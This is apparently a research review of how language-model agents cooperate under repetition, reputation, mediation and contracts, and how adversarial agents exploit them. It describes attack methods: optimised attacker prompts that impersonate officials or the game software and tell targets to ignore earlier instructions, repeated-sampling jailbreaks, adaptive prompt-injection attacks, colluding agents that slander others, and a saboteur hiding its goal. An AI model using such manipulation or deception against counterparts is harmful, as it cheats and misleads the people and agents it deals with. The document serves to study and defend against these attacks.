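Repetition means that the same players meet again. Suppose that each round has a 0.8 chance of leading to another, so that a game lasts five rounds on average. Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player that defects from the start gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, which makes 7. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good when

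2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is 0.5 or more. A supplier that delivers good parts because it wants next year's order is in this position.

Reputation extends the threat to players who never meet twice. A seller who cheats a tourist loses no repeat business, but may lose later customers who read the tourist's review. However, a player's record can be hard to interpret. Suppose Ana defects against Ben, who has been cheating everyone. If the record lists only Ana's moves, she looks like a cheat too. Her next partner would also need to know that she was playing Ben and how Ben had behaved before.

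Mediation lets players hand their move to a third party that follows a published rule. A suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. Player A then gets these points:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

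A can't do better than delegate, whatever B does. Delegating also never leaves A with 0, whereas tit-for-tat risks getting 0 in the first round because it cooperates before it knows how the other player will act. But this protection depends on the mediator's rule. In one of the sample prompts in *CoopEval*, the mediator cooperates even for a player that delegates alone, so the other player could defect and get 3.

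A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose both players agree that a defector pays the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better move, and a payment of 2 fully compensates the victim.

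### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, then under each of the four mechanisms the players can get the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating at any point in the game, even at points that play never reaches, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

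Repetition and reputation also work only if another round is likely enough. For reputation, the full result requires unlimited records that include what a player's earlier partners had done. If records leave that out or go back only a few rounds, the paper proves a weaker result about ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Under all of these mechanisms, it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract, because an agent that expects the others to do this gains nothing by acting differently. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate, and only experiments can show which equilibrium language models end up in.

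### Six models under each set of rules

The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. These six played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs above.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper one takes business from the other, so each wants to undercut slightly.
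- In the public-goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides at the same time whether to share its returns.

Every combination of models played every game under every mechanism three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Under repetition and reputation, they saw the last three rounds and were told there was a 0.8 chance of another. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the models voted and then played under the winning design. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

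A model's score depends on which models it plays, so *CoopEval* uses three metrics. The mean payoff weights all six models equally. Fitness is a model's payoff after a 1,000-step simulation in which users move to better-performing models. At each step, a model's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current mix, a process called replicator dynamics. The deviation rating ranks models by how little a user would regret switching to them, and adding copies of a model doesn't change the rating.

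The next table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The short records show a partner's own recent rounds, and the long records also show what its earlier partners had done.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Mean of all four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
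| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not computed |
| Reputation, long records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to maximise their own points. Pal and colleagues found that this instruction alone made several models defect. But these rules are meant for selfish agents, so the instruction makes the test fairer.

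Repetition worked well in two of the games and poorly in the other two, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Another problem in the public-goods game is that a player can punish a free-rider only by contributing nothing, which also hurts the third player.

Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It also had the worst deviation rating under every mechanism that allowed one, while a version of Gemini came first or tied for first.

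The average for contracts is high, but some of the results are very uneven. In the public-goods game under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Both models' scores vary widely between repetitions, but the pattern is worrying because a contract can evidently produce nearly the best total for the group while leaving one signatory worse off than if no one had cooperated.

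### What selection does to the ranking

Without a mechanism, selection removes the models that sometimes cooperate, and the average payoff falls from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average payoff rises almost to 1. Models that defect under these mechanisms lose their partners' cooperation or pay a fine, so they earn less and become rarer.

This can change how models rank. In one example from the public-goods game under contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common and second-worst after selection, presumably because it had been earning much of its income from models that later became rare. In the paper's averages for that game, it falls less far, from first to third.

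However, the near-perfect scores came from selection among six general-purpose models, none of which had been built to exploit the others. Selection also removes a model only if its owner cares about the points, and a saboteur's owner would keep running it even if it lost points.

### Why public records helped so little

The models punished defection when they could see it on a record. In the reputation games, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

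Punishment causes more trouble when partners keep changing. If Ana punishes a cheat, her record shows a defection, and her next partner may punish her for it and end up with a defection on record too. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions came up in 58 per cent of the models' written reasoning under the reputation mechanism, far more than under any other.

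The models cooperated less when they had longer records, even though longer records should have solved Ana's problem by showing whom she was punishing. They also earned higher payoffs when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with short records, the average payoff was 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 0.7, and 1.32 when it was 0.9.

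The models can use a record when its meaning is clear. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, they scored 4.96 points out of 5 with short records but only 4.33 with contracts. Tewolde suspects that the reputation games gave agents no way to agree on a norm for interpreting what they saw. If so, a different kind of reputation system might do much better.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

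In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which agents judge each other in words. In each round of their donation game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The players then swap roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

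Suppose that agents help only those with no reported defections, and that each round counts γ times as much as the one before. An agent that always helps pays *c*, then receives *b*, and so on, which is worth

(γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ<sup>2</sup>)

An agent that refuses gets 0 from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the threshold is again 0.5. Universal defection is still an equilibrium.

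The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and γ was 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped in the version with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
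| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These effects are large, although the three lowest results with gossip varied a lot between runs. When the game had a known last round, so that helping no longer made sense for a selfish agent, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some of the other models kept helping.

The wording of the messages seems to affect cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which digit was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages. This fits Tewolde's suspicion about missing norms, but the two studies used different games and models, so the question remains open.

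Liars can also exploit gossip. In the proof, recipients tell the truth because they gain nothing by lying, but they gain nothing by being honest either, so an adversary that wants to damage others would strictly prefer to lie. A false report here also reaches everyone, unlike the private trust scores in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders because they checked reports against their own experience, but the colluders may still have harmed them. In a separate test with one agent that always defected and said nothing, the others withdrew their help only gradually as reports accumulated.

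### Who enforces the rules

Contracts and mediators have to be enforceable. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) favour such intervention but point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could collect a payment. A platform that controls access can also simply ban a harmful tool.

In one example, two parties choose bargaining agents, and one of them can add a tool for checking market prices. Banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the party that loses the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party has a reason to evade the ban.

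Even an enforceable contract can't cover everything. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but if nobody can verify their effort, both will do the minimum. The paper proves that when a contract can't distinguish situations that call for different actions, selfish agents lose some welfare that no mechanism can recover.

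The proof assumes that every available mechanism leaves some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often real contracts have such gaps, which are probably not rare. The result doesn't contradict the theorem in *CoopEval*, where contracts can attach a payment to every possible move.

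Huang and colleagues propose agents that value other agents' payoffs as well as their own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that values a counterpart's point more than half as much as its own will always cooperate, because cooperating gives up 1 point to provide 2. It will cooperate even with a defector, and get 0 every round. They acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit such agents unless there is some way to certify who is cooperative.

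Certification would have to be hard to fake, and language models may not check it carefully. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether models cooperate more when shown a score indicating that their counterpart makes similar decisions. The effect varied greatly between models, and some cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Tewolde adds that it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was random. An exploiter that could forge a high score would presumably benefit just as much.

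### A market with hostile traders

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put hostile agents into a simulated market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. Either side of a trade could take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 "trolls", simple programs that always cheated. The table shows the total benefit to the average honest agent.

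| Rule added to ordinary messages | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Mediation: neutral software can carry out a trade | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance: a monitor warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts: a party that breaks a signed deal pays a penalty | 1,130 |
| Reputation: everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
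| Courts: victims can pay to file a complaint | 852 |
| Sanctions: an agent can pay 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation ranked first, but contracts did worse than having no extra rule. In *CoopEval*, one contract covered a whole game and its payments were automatic, whereas agents in this market had to negotiate a contract for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with no extra rule, and broke 21.3 per cent of the contracts that came due. The two rules that made agents pay to punish or complain ranked last, probably because each agent preferred to let others pay.

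Ng and Shen then replaced the simple trolls with language-model agents and improved their instructions over six versions. Under the most harmful version, the agents mentioned real trades and added claims that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent many tempting offers and cheated those who accepted. Honest agents' benefit fell by 13.3 per cent, and in one 50-round stretch they made 28.5 per cent fewer trades with each other. Much of the damage thus came from honest agents avoiding each other.

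The paper concludes that mediation weakens under attack but still works. That may be right, but each figure comes from a single run, and the first version of the attack raised honest agents' benefit by 14.0 per cent. The researchers attribute this to extra trade from the newcomers, but differences of this size could also be chance, in which case the 13.3 per cent loss would be hard to interpret. They did not test the improved trolls under any other rule, and the mediator was part of the simulation, so no troll could corrupt it.

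### A counterpart that wants no agreement

Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative adversaries as ongoing work, so *CoopEval* doesn't show what happens when one player wants the others to fail. Its rules suggest that an adversary could block a contract by refusing to sign, since every player must sign. An adversary could also interfere with the vote by approving only its own proposal. If there are two players and the other does the same, the winner is chosen at random, so a good design loses half the time.

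In a two-player game, this does limited damage. An agent that delegates to the mediator described earlier still gets 1 point from a counterpart that defects, so an adversary can deny it the gains from cooperation but can't push its payoff below that of mutual defection. The counterpart also loses a point by refusing to delegate, which would deter an exploiter but not an adversary.

Larger groups are more exposed to a single adversary. In the three-player public-goods game, full cooperation gives each player 1.5 points. If one player refuses to contribute, the other two get 1 point each whether they both contribute or neither does. A single refusal therefore eliminates their gain from cooperating, and if they both keep contributing, they only raise the adversary's payoff from 1 to 2. None of the four mechanisms lets them remove the adversary. The traders in Ng and Shen's market could drop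 a cheat and find another partner, but that works only when other partners are available.

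## Whether resistance holds against an opponent that learns

Most of the evidence that language models can protect themselves comes from tests against opponents that follow a fixed rule. A real counterpart can change its strategy based on what it earns. The small greedy learner that Piche and colleagues trained exploited much larger fixed models this way, and Foster could exploit even recent models in matching pennies by fitting an opponent to their recorded choices. An agent may do well in tests only because no opponent looked for its weaknesses.

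### A search guided only by profit

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test in which the attacker gets better at exploiting a particular target. The attacker is always GPT-5.2, and only its prompt changes. The search writes three variants of each prompt in its current pool, plays each variant against the target several times, and keeps the four that earned the most on average. It repeats this five times, trying at most 60 prompts. The search uses only the attacker's profit, which a real counterpart would also know, and nobody reads the conversations to decide whether an attack took place.

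Besides the split of 100 points, in which each side has costs of 30, the test had three other games, all with up to ten turns of talk:

- In the auction, an item is worth 30 to each of two bidders. The higher sealed bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid.
- In the sale, the item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. The attacker is the buyer.
- The joint project goes ahead if two players contribute at least 100 between them, and is then worth 70 to each.

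The table shows the attacker's average profit before and after the search. Each average comes from 20 new games, so the final scores don't include the luck that helped a prompt win the search.

| Target | Split of 100 | Auction | Sale | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
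| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

A deal in the split of 100 leaves only 40 points of profit to share, so when the attacker earned 65, GPT-OSS-120B lost 25. The sale and the joint project also create at most 40 points, so if the attacker averaged more than 40 in any of these three games, the target lost points on average. This happened in 12 of the 18 cases.

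In the split of 100, GPT-5.2 walked away from the attacker more often than the other targets did, but it made very bad deals when it stayed. It looks safe if you consider only the attacker's average of 39.1, which is just under 40, but the paper reports GPT-5.2's own average as −13.1. The two averages add up to 26. Since every deal adds up to 40 and every failure to 0, 13 of the 20 negotiations must have ended in a deal, and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on average in those 13.

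The paper describes its 95 per cent confidence intervals as intervals for the increase in profit, but they are centred on the final profit. For GPT-OSS-120B in the split of 100, the increase is 44.5, yet the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. GPT-5.2's interval in the same game is 25.3 to 52.9, or 39.1 plus or minus 13.8, while its increase is 18.9. If we treat the starting profit as exact, that increase could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 33. The least certain result is Qwen3-32B's in the auction, where the increase is 6.0 with a margin of error of at least 5.3. The mistake makes the results look more precise than they are, but it doesn't reverse any of them.

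Wang and colleagues write that the attackers relied mainly on ordinary negotiating tactics, such as urgency and made-up constraints, rather than prompt injection. Their published examples don't fit this very well. In many of them, the attacker impersonates an official or the software running the game, and in several it tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions. In others, it misstates how the payoffs work. A developer could probably stop some of these attacks by making it clear to the model that a counterpart's messages carry no authority, but that wouldn't help against a buyer that just argues well for a low price. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the profit came from each kind of message.

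*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) compares eight ways of preparing an agent's strategy and reports similar results. An attacker rewrote its strategy over ten rounds against each finished agent, and all eight agents' payoffs fell in the early rounds.

### Rules learned from past attacks

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to build a defence. They collected the games in which a target model had done worst and asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They put these rules at the start of its prompt, without changing its weights. The next table shows the target's average profit in the split of 100 against the attacker that had exploited it.

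| Target | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

No target lost points on average any more, which is a large improvement for a few lines of text. But an even split would have given each of them 20, and none got half of that. Either the attacker still took most of the gains or many negotiations failed. For Qwen3-32B it was probably the former, because its interval has zero width, which suggests that it got exactly 5 points every time and the attacker got 35. Wang and colleagues don't report how the targets with rules treat honest counterparts, so we don't know how many deals this defence would lose.

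The attacker in this test still used the prompt it had found before the rules existed. Only one sentence, at the end of the paper's conclusion, addresses whether a new search could get around the rules. It reports, without numbers, preliminary evidence that the targets mostly hold up against newly optimised attackers, with a minority of cases needing more rounds of attack and defence.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old ones. Go should, if anything, be easier to defend than bargaining, because the moves are limited and nobody can lie about the rules.

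A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look almost perfect. *CoDeL* (2026) describes several ways of training a defence against prompt injection. When the attacks came from a fixed, standard collection, their success rate fell from 40.4 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds of training and later reached zero. The success rate rose from 27.3 to 66.2 per cent when the researchers froze the defender and let only the attacker improve.

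### Repeated tries without learning

An attacker that succeeds more often when it gets more attempts hasn't necessarily learned anything. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticise research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developer forbids. One well-known comparison gave a new method 392 attempts at each request and its rival only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

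Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeated sampling as the baseline that more sophisticated attacks have to beat.

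Wang and colleagues' study has no such baseline. Its final scores come from a single prompt for each target, so repeated tries don't inflate them. But the study compares them with the scores of the attacker's original prompt, and the best of 60 variants written without feedback might also have done much better than that prompt. The targets are clearly exploitable, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning.

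### Fifteen rounds against a target with no memory

The question is easier to answer for *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) because it includes control experiments. Its benchmark, published in July 2026, has 21 scenarios in which an agent must do a job while handling text from an attacker. In one, the agent decides whether to accept a conference paper and the attacker writes the rebuttal to the reviews. In another, the agent helps with code and its prompt contains an earlier user's password. Software checks whether the agent did what it shouldn't, such as accepting a paper whose scores were too low. The agent has nothing to gain from cooperating with the attacker, so the scenarios test security rather than bargaining.

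Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the replies to them and feedback from the checking software. The target started every round with no memory of the previous ones. The table shows the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
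|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| All three | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

(The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the website of the ICML conference gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

A one-round test would have missed nearly all of these failures. But repetition alone could produce a rise of this size. At the first-round rate of 3 in 945, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success only 4.7 per cent of the time, well below the observed 11.4 per cent, but three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 per cent, which would raise the 15-try figure to about 13 per cent.

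Jain and colleagues therefore removed the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36, although both had 15 attempts in each battle. If each of the 540 attempts without memory had had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been less than 1 in 200.

This is good evidence that history matters, at least in these scenarios, but the control doesn't show how the attackers used it. They may have worked out how the target reasons, or just avoided repeating what had failed. The benefit also depended heavily on the attacker. With history, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

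The researchers then took 62 successful attacks and replayed the same messages in the same order, with no attacker present to adapt them. The replays worked against the original target 67.2 per cent of the time. If the original attacks had succeeded by luck, with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, no more than about 14 per cent of the replays should have worked. So the attackers needed history to find these messages, but they had mostly found ones that work reliably on that target and can be reused without it.

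Against the other two models, the replays worked only 11.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that attacks are specific to their target, but the success rate varied widely with the direction of transfer. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself, whereas attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Testing a model with attacks recorded against an easier target may therefore make the model look safer than it is.

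Jain and colleagues also tested a defence against an attacker that could adapt to it, which Wang and colleagues' main test didn't do. They added a paragraph telling the target to trust the main material over later additions that contradict it. In six scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent. Successes fell from 13 in 45 battles to none in the paper-reviewing scenario, but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. A small trial with ordinary tasks found no loss of helpfulness (22 of 30 answers were helpful without the paragraph and 23 with it). Simple rules can evidently remain effective against an adaptive attacker when they address the right weakness, although the attacker had only 15 rounds and its success rate was still rising in the last one.

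### Whether good persuaders are hard to persuade

Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, tested whether the models that are best at exploiting others are also the hardest to exploit. If they are, a developer could learn about both from one test. In the game, one model has just won $100 in a lottery, and another, playing a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, has ten turns to get the money. A third model counts only cash that the lottery winner explicitly hands over. Eight models played each other in both roles, for 280 games. Each model received two chess-style ratings, one as a persuader and one as a resister.

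| Model | Rating as persuader | Rating as resister | Games in which it kept all $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 | 20.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 1600 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 | 65.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 1646 | 42.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 1502 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1354 | 1550 | 8.6% |

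Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting persuasion are largely independent skills, because the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.33 and isn't statistically significant. This is a weak argument, because with only eight models even a large correlation can fail a significance test. The paper's alternative calculation, which uses ratings instead of ranks, gives 0.63. The two worst persuaders are also the two worst resisters, and without them the rank correlation falls to about −0.54. Weak models may be bad at both skills, but the remaining six are too few to show how the skills are related among stronger models.

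Every model has a higher rating as a resister than as a persuader, which Sakhawat and Sadab call a defensive advantage. The gap comes partly from the scoring, which treats $50 as the break-even point between equally rated players. Persuaders took about $20 a game on average, so resisters' ratings rose even though they gave money away.

GPT-5.2 was the best resister in *AREG*, where no opponent took more than 10 per cent of its money on average. Yet it lost points to Wang and colleagues' optimised attacker, which was another copy of GPT-5.2 with a better prompt. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but *AREG*'s ranking seems to carry over in part, because GPT-5.2 also gave up the least to the optimised attacker in three of the four games. Tests against unoptimised opponents may show which model is harder to exploit but badly underestimate how much a determined attacker could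 take from it.

Models that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38), while those that flatly refused tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a refusal invites further argument. Models may also refuse more often when they are already under heavy pressure, so the negative correlation isn't yet a reason to train agents to stop refusing.

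### Targets that cannot learn

In Wang and colleagues' games, the target could see the current negotiation but remembered nothing from earlier ones, while the search kept improving the attacker. Jain and colleagues' targets forgot everything after each round. Such tests are realistic for an agent without stored memory, because an attacker can often start a new conversation. They show how much an attacker can learn about a target, but not whether a target that remembered earlier attacks would learn to resist.

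In one comparison, Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds, and the same attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. Nearly all of the improvement came from a scenario in which the agent writes up action items from a meeting, where wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper-reviewing scenario.

An agent with memory could lose more than a frozen target does, because an attacker can also manipulate what the agent learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited its counterpart by steering what the counterpart learned. An agent may also fail to use what it remembers. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves that no single strategy in its negotiation games is best against every opponent, so an agent has to adapt to do well. It also reports that models given a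 record of past negotiations may fail to adapt even when asked to. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), which put three models into groups of five agents, some models earned less than others from the start and still did after ten rounds.

When both sides learn, improvement is hard to measure because an agent can improve and still lose more than before if its opponents improve faster. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) therefore compares the old and new versions of an agent against the same reference opponents, drawn from those it has faced before. This shows whether the agent has improved, but testing whether it is still exploitable also requires training a new attacker against the new version.

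## Whether agents act on what they learn about a hostile counterpart

Remembering past attacks helps an agent only if it then behaves differently. It has to notice that a counterpart is hostile, keep a record of this for the next meeting, and change its offers and votes accordingly. In recent experiments, language models have mostly managed the first two steps, and many of the failures come at the third.

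### Twenty negotiations with a saboteur

The most detailed evidence comes from TASMAN, the test in which Sarker and colleagues had five parties negotiate over a project while one of them, the saboteur, secretly wanted no deal. A deal sets one of four options for each of five issues, which makes 1,024 deals possible. Each party privately scores the options and prefers no deal to one that scores below its minimum. In the main setting, only eight to ten deals in each game meet the minimums of all four honest parties.

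The parties take turns proposing a deal for up to 15 rounds. The others vote without seeing each other's votes, and the proposer counts as voting yes. The first proposal to get four votes becomes the agreement. The same five parties play 20 different games in a row, and the researchers ran each series ten times.

Two of the honest parties are hard bargainers, prompted to hold out for more than their minimum. The other two are more willing to settle. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three parties that are more willing to settle. The saboteur must give reasons that fit its cover identity.

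The main results cover two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without trust scores, these models reached a deal in 36.5 to 47 per cent of games, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached one in 94.5 per cent. DeepSeek's deals almost always met every honest party's minimum, so the saboteur hardly harmed it and trust scores had little left to improve.

### Three ways of forming trust

After each game, every agent reads the full transcript and updates its trust in each counterpart, which starts at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods:

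- In the beta reputation system, the model only counts a counterpart's good and bad acts. A formula turns the counts into a score, (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2), with older acts counting less. Three good acts and one bad one give 4/6, or 0.67.
- In the rubric method, the model rates each counterpart on five fixed measures, such as how often it cast one of the two votes that sank a proposal. The new score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest rating. A counterpart with a score of 0.5 and a rating of 0.2 drops to 0.41.
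- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria and the scores update in the same way.

An agent detects the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than every honest party, which would happen one time in four with random scores. In the main setting, agents did so in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. The best scoring method depended on the model. Averaged over the series, agents using free-form scores detected the saboteur about 98 per cent of the time with Gemini but 75 to 89 per cent with Grok. With the rubric, the rates were about 75 per cent for Gemini and 96 per cent for Grok. With the beta system, both stayed above 89 per cent.

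Grok was also harder to detect as a saboteur. When Sarker and colleagues mixed the models, honest agents detected a Gemini saboteur in about 97 to 99 per cent of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89 to 96 per cent.

### What the scores changed

Some agents received only their scores. Others also received guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal.

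| Scores and guidance | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta scores alone | 53.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Beta scores with guidance | 50.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric scores alone | 48.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric scores with guidance | 45.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
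| Free-form scores alone | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Free-form scores with guidance | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never raised the agreement rate significantly. With both scores and guidance, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than with no scores. Gemini formed the most accurate scores but gained at most 16 points, 12 of which appeared with scores alone. With two hard bargainers, neither scores alone nor scores with guidance changed Gemini's agreement rate significantly.

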